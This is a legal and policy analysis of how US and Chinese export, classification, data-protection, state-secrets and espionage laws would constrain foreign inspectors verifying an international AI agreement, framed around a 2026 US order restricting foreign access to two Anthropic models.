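The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in January. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action as of June. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A new version could give BIS clear authority to require licences for foreign testers who never receive a copy of a model. An inspection agreement would then need an exemption even for remote tests.

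### The best case for Commerce

Commerce's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's own staff. Some employees work directly with model weights, and a person who has the weights has the technology itself. Harvard Law Review rejects most of the government's theory but concludes that access to weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein also thinks export law fits weights best, though he warns that controlling them could shut out the researchers best able to fix the problem. This argument could support the part of the order that covered foreign engineers in California, but it doesn't justify cutting off customers, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the server.

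Commerce could argue that the restriction covers customers because some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The EAR already restrict certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information needed to develop or use them. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user that kind of information, the user would have received it regardless of whether the model itself had been released. But Commerce restricted the models by name and did not identify the forbidden answers or the controlled items they might help produce. Most answers, such as a summary of a contract, would have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

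Commerce would therefore have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that all foreign use had to stop because the filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. Anthropic disputed that the filters were too weak. The argument also conflicts with BIS's position that potential access to technology is not a release, because foreign users have only potential access to an answer the model has not yet written.

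Commerce could also argue that large-scale access to a model gives away so much that it amounts to release. In a process called distillation, a rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. Anthropic had complained that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, did this to its models.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of software that machines run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

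The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because distillation can transfer a valuable ability without reconstructing any of the original code. However, the argument depends on the number of queries, so it is much more persuasive against a company that runs millions of them through thousands of accounts than against a testing institute with a fixed set of questions.

Commerce might also have looked for legal authority outside export law. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, and its powers cover "transactions" as well as exports. But the statute behind those sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this basis would have been even weaker than the one Commerce chose.

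Critics also make some weak arguments. One is that Fable 5 fell under the EAR's exclusion for published software because it was so widely available. The public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5 at all. Such access is quite different from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

On balance, the critics' reading of the rules as they stood in June is better, at least for customers who received only ordinary answers. The government had a stronger case for the weights and for answers that contained controlled information, and it could have written a narrower order covering either.

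### A lawsuit without a known answer

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the US government over the order on 23 June. The company was an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the models were informational materials.

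The government lifted the order a week later. No court is known to have ruled on Legion's arguments, and judges often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply. Export cases are also hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore generally has to show that the government exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

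The November rule on remote access to advanced chips did not settle the matter either. It does not address foreigners who send questions to a model. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS narrowed its old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements, which suggests that the government may now read BIS's powers more broadly than BIS did in 2014.

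Mayer Brown suggests that next time BIS could also publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Inspectors would then at least know in advance which models needed a licence.

### Foreign testing institutes lose ground

The US gave close allies no special treatment in June. Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The source was anonymous and the only one cited, but later events were consistent with the claim. The exemption of 26 June covered selected partners and their staff, not Britain as a country. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while one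 at AISI had no general right to.

Delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July and asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

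Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, the Financial Times reported. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, and IT Pro could not confirm a reason (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

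A legal cause is therefore unconfirmed. The June controls had ended two months earlier, and AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so there was evidently no general ban on foreign testing. Anthropic alone could still have received an order without outsiders knowing, because is-informed letters are confidential and the June letter became known only because Anthropic announced it. An informal request is also possible. On 26 June another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Mayer Brown describes no licence requirement behind that decision.

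Later in September the problem spread. AISI would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic, according to reports described in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to models before release. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) described this as coming after a White House hold. That description suggests the US government helped cause at least part of the interruption, but the hold could have been a binding order or a request that the companies chose to follow. It also doesn't establish why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks earlier.

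In response to the September dispute, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought the dispute showed the weakness of an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models, and wanted governments to make testing mandatory. A British law could require companies that want to sell in Britain to submit their models for testing, but it would not remove an American licence requirement. A company facing both might keep the model off the British market.

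### Asking questions and holding weights

The law is favourable to inspectors who only query a model, but in practice they could still lose access. Commerce's theory may well have been wrong, yet Anthropic obeyed within hours while publicly disagreeing. Legion took 11 days to file a complaint in court. Given the penalties for violating export law, few companies would keep a foreign inspector connected while waiting for a judge to rule. A government could exploit this to delay an awkward test, even if doing so broke a treaty commitment.

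An inspector could largely address the worry about distillation by agreeing to a cap on the number of questions and letting the laboratory keep a log. Controlled outputs are a harder problem, because an inspector has to try to bring out dangerous abilities in order to measure them. In April, for example, AISI tested an early version of Mythos on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Tests like that can produce the information that Commerce has the strongest claim to control, so the most useful questions may also be the most likely to need a licence.

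An inspector who receives a copy of the weights to take abroad faces a higher legal barrier at the start, because taking them abroad is certainly an export. The control list no longer has an entry for weights, but BIS can still require a licence by letter, as it did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after promising not to enforce that entry.

Once an inspector has a working copy of the weights on computers outside the US, the Commerce Department could not switch it off the way Anthropic switched off its own service. It could still forbid the laboratory to send updates and threaten the inspector with penalties for passing the weights on. This independence is valuable to the inspector, but it also gives Washington a strong reason to refuse the transfer. An inspector who examines the weights only on the laboratory's own machines has little of this independence, because the visit may still need a licence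 and the laboratory can end it at any moment.

Inspectors would be easier to identify than ordinary customers. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign, whereas an inspection agency could supply a short list of names, nationalities and employers. Commerce exempted selected partners and their foreign staff two weeks after its first letter, without waiting for Congress. It could exempt a list of inspectors in the same way before they started work, though it could also withdraw that exemption by letter unless the law prevented it.

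## What do US classification and data security rules forbid?

An export licence does not entitle an inspector to see classified information, which other officials control under other laws. The main classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* lists it as the governing order, and no replacement is known. Under this order, officials cannot classify information just because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so most private AI work is unclassified.

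### Why most private AI work isn't classified

An official can classify information only if four conditions hold, according to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*. The official must have the authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapon systems, intelligence methods or technology that bears on national security. And the official must reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security.

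The weights of a leading commercial model could well meet the last two conditions, but they normally fail the test of government ownership or control, because the company paid for the training and decides who sees the weights. The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. No agency originated the weights of the two Claude models, so Commerce did not control them in this sense in June 2026, even though it decided which foreigners could use the models.

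This protection depends on AI development staying private. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to play a major role in the projects that an agreement would cover. If the Pentagon paid a laboratory to build a frontier model, the code, weights and training records could all count as produced "for" the government, and officials could classify much of what inspectors need. A government might sign such contracts to keep inspectors out. The order forbids classifying information to hide a violation of the law, but a foreign government would have little chance of enforcing that rule.

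### Private information that the government can restrict anyway

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review patent applications. If they conclude that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who breaks one can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. These orders probably matter little for training methods, which laboratories tend to keep secret rather than patent. They could matter more if inspectors asked a chip designer to explain a security feature it had applied to patent.

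Restricted Data is a broader exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 uses this term for information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Unless the government has declassified it, this information is restricted from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. The government's position is that this applies whoever creates the information.

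The courts have never fully settled whether the government can enforce this against private citizens. In 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author said he had used only unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

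An AI model could create the same problem if it combined public facts into a workable weapon design. A Biden White House memorandum required the Energy Department to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. Foreign inspectors might want to run similar tests, but more accurate answers would be more likely to contain Restricted Data. Laboratory staff without a clearance could not reliably tell whether an answer contained any, because they don't know which details are secret. It would be safer for American experts with clearances to read the answers and give the inspectors only a score, but the inspectors would have to trust that score.

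### Where classified material could turn up

Classification rules are most likely to apply to models adapted for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) that a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to help protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

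If an intelligence agency trains a commercial model further on classified reports, the original weights stay unclassified, but the adapted weights are probably classified, since models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data. Under the executive order, anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its classification. An inspector could therefore examine the original model but could not compare it with the agency's version to see how much the extra training had changed it.

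Government test results are a newer source of secrets. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". By August the White House was moving ahead with the scheme but had kept the evaluation standards classified, according to *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026).

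When a developer lends the government a model for testing, the government produces the test results and can classify them. The model does not become government property, and the June order provides for protecting the developer's confidentiality and intellectual property. If an international agreement limited models' hacking abilities, a laboratory might hold the best evidence of compliance and be unable to show it to inspectors. The inspectors could run their own tests, and the government would not own those scores, but an engineer who had read the classified assessment could not tell them whether their result matched it.

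Data centres can also hold classified information, even if the operator has never seen a classified document. The customer's identity, the number of chips it uses, or the times it uses them might be classified. The Congressional Research Service expects that help with data centre security could include joint testing and shared information. An operator might therefore hold classified warnings about how foreign spies could break in, and it could not show these to an inspector who asked how secure the site was.

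### Who can allow disclosure

Neither a company nor its security officer can decide to show classified information to a foreign government. The agency that originated the information can consent to its disclosure, or the president can order it. If a file contains classified information from several agencies, each may have to agree.

An interagency committee oversees the national policy on disclosing classified military information. Under this policy, the recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the United States must gain at least as much as it gives away. China would almost certainly fail the first requirement, so very senior officials would have to approve an exception before its inspectors could see a defence model. The Director of National Intelligence sets the policy for intelligence. Restricted Data is harder to share because the Atomic Energy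 Act itself limits which foreign governments may receive it, and Congress has had to amend the Act for arms control.

For most ordinary classified information, a president who wanted an AI agreement would mainly have to persuade the agencies, and perhaps the voters, that a rival should see that information.

Under the Espionage Act, an employee who wilfully gives national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. Giving it to a foreign government, with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or benefit the other country, can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty. The benefit condition would be easy to meet in an inspection, because the inspectors' government wants the information for its own use. Passing on Restricted Data in such circumstances is a separate crime.

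If the employee believed that a treaty required the disclosure, that belief could help them dispute intent. But the inspector would still not be entitled to the information unless the treaty had domestic force or officials had approved the disclosure. The company could also lose the clearance it needs for government work.

### Personal data in training sets and chat logs

A laboratory with no government customers may still hold data about millions of Americans. The Justice Department restricts access to such data under 28 CFR Part 202, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025). The rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025, names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (eCFR, *Determination of Countries of Concern*).

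The rule applies to bulk data, and the threshold depends on how sensitive the data are:

| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

If a data set mixes these types, the lowest relevant threshold applies. An AI company's user logs could easily qualify. Names linked to email addresses don't count as sensitive identifiers on their own, but they do once the company links them to IP addresses. Conversations in which users describe their symptoms may count as health data. The rule mostly doesn't cover text from the open web, because it excludes data that is already public in widely distributed media. That exclusion would not cover a training set built from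 licensed hospital records.

The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or had names removed. Under export law, by contrast, a laboratory can sometimes store an encrypted file abroad without this counting as an export.

However, the rule restricts only certain transactions. It prohibits selling or licensing the data to a country of concern or a "covered person", such as a company based there. It allows some employment, investment and service contracts that give such a person access, but only if the American company meets federal security requirements. The rule may not cover data shared without payment. In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American researcher may give bulk genetic data to a co-author in a country of concern because the researcher receives no money or other valuable consideration in return.

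An unpaid inspection looks similar. But a laboratory that hired a Chinese institute as its auditor would have a service contract, and a laboratory that charged the institute for access would probably be making a prohibited sale. Even an unpaid inspection might worry a cautious lawyer if the laboratory accepted it in return for permission to sell its models in China, because that permission is worth money.

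Testing a model can raise the same problem as reading its training data. In another of the department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide. If the company knows or should know that the right prompts could extract the data, it may not sell a subscription to a covered person. So the developer of such a model could break the rule by selling an ordinary account to a Chinese institute that wanted to test it.

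The rule treats visitors differently than export law does. A Chinese citizen who is in the United States counts as a US person, and one who lives in the Netherlands and works for an international agency isn't a covered person, unless the Justice Department has individually designated her as one. This would make it easier for an agency to employ Chinese staff. It would help less with an inspector sent by the Chinese government, because giving her the data could amount to giving it to that government, which is a country of concern under the rule.

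The rule already has an exemption that an AI agreement could use. The main prohibitions and restrictions do not apply to transactions to the extent that they are required or authorised by federal law or "pursuant to an international agreement" that the United States has joined. The rule lists 15 agreements, including four with China on customs, criminal investigations, taxes and science. The word "including" before the list suggests that others qualify too. The wording does not limit the exemption to treaties that the Senate has approved, though a mere political understanding might not count as an agreement.

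The phrase "to the extent" matters to drafters because if an agreement authorised inspectors to see training data but did not mention user logs, the exemption might not cover the logs. The government could also rely on a separate exemption for its official business, which covers any authorised activity of a federal department and transactions under an agreement with the government (the full text is on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations). A department could therefore run a trial inspection before the two countries had signed anything.

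### One building, two customers

Suppose a data centre in Texas has 10,000 AI chips. A commercial laboratory uses 9,000 of them for a training run, and a defence agency uses the other 1,000 for classified work. The two customers share a power supply, a storage system and a team of engineers. Chinese inspectors arrive to check that nobody has exceeded a cap of 10²⁵ operations per training run.

The commercial run isn't classified, but the inspectors could see little of it safely. If classified files had reached the shared storage, the operator would have to treat the whole system as classified until officials cleared it. Engineers who served both customers might reveal something about the defence work when answering questions about the commercial run. Even the building's power log could be a problem, though export law probably doesn't cover it. The inspectors could subtract the laboratory's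 share to work out when the defence chips were busy, and a sudden burst of activity might coincide with a military operation.

The operator could fix most of this by giving the defence agency its own room, with a separate electricity meter, network, storage and staff. The inspectors could then count all 9,000 commercial chips, read their power log and interview the engineers who work only on the commercial side. Code and weights would still be subject to export law, and any bulk personal data would need the exemption. If the agency's model began as a copy of the commercial one, the original would stay on the commercial side, where inspectors could test it.

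Even with separation, the inspectors would not know what the other 1,000 chips were doing. If these were Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, each would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Together they would reach the cap in roughly 290 days, or sooner with newer chips. The gap left by one small room is therefore tolerable in an agreement that lasts a few months, but not several years.

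Many such rooms would be a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run over a network. An agreement that exempted defence rooms would therefore need to cap the total number of chips in them as well as the number in each. Inspectors could count the chips before the agency installed its classified software, then check from outside the room that its network cables were too slow for joint training. The agency would have to let a rival know how many chips it had, and might first have to declassify the number.

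## What does Chinese law forbid showing to foreign inspectors?

China's definition of a state secret does not depend on who owns the information. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) applies to any matter with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified by legal procedures. It lists science and technology and economic development alongside defence and diplomacy, and the national secrecy administration can add other matters. American officials, by contrast, can rarely classify private AI work, because the government must first own or control the information.

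A Chinese laboratory would need to check this law first, and then others on espionage, data, personal information and exports. Some of these other laws apply to files that nobody has marked secret.

### State secrets and work secrets

Central and provincial bodies can designate secrets at all three levels (top secret, secret and confidential), and city-level bodies can designate them at the lower two. These bodies can also delegate this power to other organisations, usually for up to five years, under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's 2025 rules on designating secrets (*国家秘密定密管理规定*). An organisation can apply if it often produces secrets, defined as an average of at least six a year over three years. A private laboratory with no government work would be very unlikely to qualify, but one that builds models for the armed forces might.

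The 2025 rules give private laboratories some protection by barring officials from designating trade secrets, or anything already lawfully public, as state secrets. Proprietary training code is normally a trade secret, so an official who followed the rules would not classify it. Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights online, and officials could not later designate those weights as state secrets.

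It can be hard to know in advance what is secret. Officials work from lists that name the secret items in each field and their levels. They need to disclose a list only to the people it concerns, and the 2025 rules allow the list itself to be secret. An item may also fit the law's definition without appearing on any list. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), which implements the law, requires a state body or a company that handles secrets to protect such an item first and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have another ten working days to decide. A question about one file could therefore delay an inspection by four weeks.

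Combining harmless data can also create a state secret. Under the 2025 rules, if combined data become precise or extensive enough to meet the law's definition, the holder must protect them and ask the central department for that field to decide their status. A register of every AI chip in China could well be a state secret, even though one laboratory's chip count probably is not. The low-technology inspection scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe starts with such a register.

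The law allows officials to give state secrets to foreigners. The 2010 version required approval from a central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement, according to the comparison of texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The current version refers only to "relevant state provisions", and the implementing regulations require a review, a confidentiality agreement and supervision. Beijing could therefore show a secret to a foreign inspectorate without amending the statute. The laboratory could not make that decision, because the body that designated the secret must agree before an outside organisation sees it. Staff who handle secrets also need approval to travel abroad, according to Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*, so an inspectorate could not interview them in Geneva without it.

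In 2024 legislators added a category of "work secrets" to the State Secrets Law. These are matters that state bodies, or organisations that handle state secrets, produce or obtain in their duties. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would have some adverse effect. Central departments define them for their own fields. NBC Chicago reported that Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School called this article "the most problematic" in the revision because departments might apply the label too eagerly. Geotechnopolit (2024) replied in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the category mainly binds officials and resembles the "controlled unclassified information" that US agencies protect.

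The wording supports Geotechnopolit on ordinary private laboratories. But inspectors would also want to compare a laboratory's account with government records, such as what it told its regulator before releasing a model. An official could withhold those records as work secrets.

### Espionage without a state secret

Giving a foreigner a file that is not a state secret can still be espionage. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) forbids stealing or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or other documents, data and objects "related to national security or interests". The recipient can be any overseas institution, organisation or individual, not just a spy agency, so an international inspectorate would count.

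Legislators added the words about documents and data in 2023 but did not define them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that Chinese officials could treat any document or data as relevant to national security. The agency's job is to warn American companies about such risks, and Geotechnopolit says foreigners have exaggerated the danger of China's recent security laws. But the warning is fair on the text alone. A laboratory would have to guess whether officials regard its total computing power as a matter of national interest.

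China's Criminal Law normally punishes illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign body with five to ten years in prison. More serious cases can bring a life sentence or, if the harm to the state is especially grave, the death penalty. Laboratory staff would therefore be taking a serious risk unless the government had approved the disclosure, in which case they could argue that they provided nothing illegally.

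Officials may decide whether something was secret only after an investigation has begun. Under Article 38, the secrecy authorities determine whether material in a criminal case is a state secret or intelligence, and the implementing regulations give them 30 days, extendable by another 30. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database about Chinese oil wells. His defenders said officials had classified the database only after the sale. Records of chips and electricity use are similar industrial information.

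State security officers can also examine electronic equipment and bar anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving the country. An agreement could give the inspectors immunity from these powers, but the engineers who answered their questions would still be subject to the law after the inspectors left.

### Data for foreign authorities

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so logs, code and model weights all count as data.

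The law sets stricter rules for "important data", broadly data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Government departments catalogue the important data in their own industries using a national standard from March 2024, which Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls the technical backbone of the system. Important data may leave China only after a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

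The category of important data is easier to work with than it was in 2021. Since March 2024, a company need not apply for an assessment of important data unless officials have told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important. From 20 August 2026, holders of important data must also assess their risks every year, according to Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026). A laboratory will therefore probably know before an inspection whether it holds important data.

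Article 36 applies even to data that are not sensitive. Without approval from the competent Chinese authorities, nobody in China may give data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities", in the official translation that China Justice Observer reprints. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, treats the article as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign authorities directly. Sharing even a power log, which US export law probably doesn't restrict, would need approval if the inspector worked for a foreign law enforcement authority.

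The law doesn't define such an authority, but Chinese lawyers use the term "law enforcement" for regulators that investigate and fine companies as well as for police. The EU's AI Office would probably count, and BIS almost certainly would, since it has its own criminal investigators. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) suggested that the restriction might even cover foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes.

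Article 36 probably doesn't cover an international inspectorate, because the inspectorate would enforce no country's law and would report on whether a government had kept its promise, without punishing companies. This argument is much weaker if the inspectorate passes its files to national governments that can use them against the laboratory, or if the inspector is an official on loan from BIS. Few laboratories would want to risk being wrong, because the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and officials can revoke the company's business licence.

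A treaty would not remove the need for approval either. Article 36 directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under relevant laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The ban on unapproved disclosure is in a separate sentence, which makes no exception for treaties. If China had promised access, the government would be obliged to the other party to approve the disclosure, but the laboratory would still have to wait for that approval. The US rule on bulk personal data, by contrast, exempts transactions that an international agreement authorises.

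### Personal information

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to the user conversations that some inspection schemes would examine, and to personal details in training data. Article 38 offers a company several ways to send such information abroad, including an official security assessment, certification, or a standard contract with the recipient. The route depends largely on how many people the data describe, counted from 1 January of the same year:

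| Personal information sent abroad | What an ordinary company usually needs |
|---|---|
| Under 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three procedures |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

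A popular chatbot easily exceeds the highest threshold. The assessment can take 45 working days or longer, though the result is valid for three years. Regulators enforce these rules against foreign companies. Cory reports that in September 2025 they penalised the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval.

It is less clear whether Article 38 applies if the inspector reads the conversations in Hangzhou and takes nothing home. The article covers information that a company provides outside China. Under the regulator's guidance, this includes letting a foreign organisation search Chinese data remotely, but an inspector reading a screen in Hangzhou is inside China. Article 41 closes much of this gap. Like Article 36 of the Data Security Law, it requires approval before a company gives personal information stored in China to foreign judicial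 or law enforcement bodies, wherever their staff are.

Article 38 allows companies to transfer user data under the conditions in a treaty or agreement that China has joined, so an AI agreement could set a different procedure from the usual ones. Article 41 only directs the authorities to handle requests in line with treaties, and it still requires approval.

### Supplying technology to a foreigner

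The Export Control Law of 2020 covers the transfer of controlled items out of China and their supply by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign organisations and individuals. The rule on supply is not limited by location, so supplying controlled technology to an American in Hangzhou can require a licence, much as a deemed export can in California. Controlled items include related technical documents and other data. The 2024 regulations on dual-use items mention exhibitions and cooperation with foreigners as possible transfers.

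The American rule is more precise, because the EAR define what counts as a release and which of a visitor's nationalities matters. The Chinese law doesn't define supply in this way, so it is hard to tell whether letting an inspector read a document under supervision, without taking a copy, counts as supplying it.

The law firm HSF Kramer reports that China's dual-use control list covers AI and automation technologies as well as semiconductors. The list has no known entry for the weights of general-purpose models. But Article 12 requires an exporter to apply for a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows or should know that the export might endanger national security and interests, or if the authorities notify it of such a risk. This notice is much like the is-informed letter that Anthropic received in June 2026. A Chinese laboratory that prepared to show its best closed model to Americans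 should expect such a notice.

Article 32 affects inspections more directly, because it requires anyone in China who gives foreigners information related to export control to do so lawfully, and forbids it entirely if it could endanger national security and interests. American officials still visit Chinese companies to check how they use American goods, under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, and China's Commerce Ministry helps arrange the visits. These visits are a small precedent for inspecting AI chips, but each one depends on the ministry's cooperation.

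Chinese export restrictions depend partly on the inspector's employer. In December 2024 the Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use items to American military users. While that ban stands, an inspector from the US Defense Department could not lawfully receive listed technology. American rules similarly obstruct visitors from Chinese military intelligence.

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or allows only under licence. HSF Kramer lists several AI entries from the December 2023 edition, including speech synthesis, "AI interactive interface technology", automatic marking of exam papers and personalised recommendations. The government added the entries on recommendations and interactive interfaces in 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business.

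These entries define technologies by what they do, mostly regardless of how powerful the model is. A laboratory might need a licence to show the code behind a modest speech product but not to show the code that trained a far more capable model. However, the entry on interactive interfaces includes technology for understanding what users mean, which an official could interpret broadly enough to cover almost any chatbot.

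### Manus and the 2026 investment rules

In 2026 the Chinese government tightened its control over AI companies and staff that move abroad. Manus, an AI start-up, had moved employees and operations to Singapore before Meta bought it. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the purchase and said it violated outbound investment laws, without specifying which ones.

About a month later the State Council, China's cabinet, published rules on overseas investment that took effect on 1 July. They give the government a comprehensive legal basis for undoing completed deals and forbid transferring staff abroad in sensitive sectors without approval. Investors may not get around an export ban by sending technicians to another country, "providing technical guidance across borders, or arranging cross-border training". Under these rules, an engineer's explanation can therefore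 count as a transfer of technology even if the engineer hands over no files.

The rules apply to investors, so they would not normally cover an inspection in Hangzhou. They could cover one at a data centre that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia. If the company's engineers travelled there to explain a training system to inspectors, and the system contained technology that China bans from export, Chinese officials might treat the explanation as forbidden guidance. The rules don't specify which transfers China would block on security grounds, and leaving China evidently didn't protect Manus.

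Inspectors could themselves be barred from leaving China. Two decrees from April 2026 allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China. An inspectorate that hired an American auditing firm would need to know whether the firm also checked compliance with US sanctions.

### An American inspector in Hangzhou

Suppose a civilian US official visits a private laboratory in Hangzhou that does no military work. No inspection agreement is in force, and she asks for the kinds of material a Chinese inspector might request in Virginia.

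| What she asks for | Chinese laws most likely to apply | Whose permission the laboratory would seek |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Article 36; perhaps the Counter-Espionage Law | The "competent authorities", which Article 36 doesn't name |
| Training code | The same, plus export control or the technology catalogue | Also the Commerce Ministry |
| Training data and user conversations | Article 36, the rules on important data and the Personal Information Protection Law | Also the Cyberspace Administration |
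| Closed model weights | Article 36 and export control; perhaps the Counter-Espionage Law | Also the Commerce Ministry |
| Ordinary answers from a public model | Probably none | Nobody's |

The biggest difference from the American case is in the training logs. Export law probably wouldn't restrict a record of chips, hours and electricity in Virginia, but a log in Hangzhou might show that the laboratory had used Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of US export rules. An American official who read such a log would see evidence for an American prosecution, whatever the purpose of her visit. That would make it much easier to describe her as law enforcement under Article 36, and the laboratory would have its own reasons to refuse. An agreement could reduce the problem by forbidding the use of inspection records in export cases, though Washington might find that hard to accept.

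The code and the closed weights would also be trade secrets, which China protects separately, most recently in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026). If the laboratory had published its weights, the inspector could download them at home, but she would still have to ask for logs and code to prove that the published model was the one the training run produced.

User conversations are a little easier to share with foreign inspectors if many of the users live outside China. Since 2024 a company may send foreign users' information back abroad without the usual procedures, as long as it has added no Chinese personal information or important data during processing. The laboratory could offer a sample of those conversations, but the sample would not show how people in China use the model. Article 41 would still apply to the data stored in China if the inspector counted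 as law enforcement.

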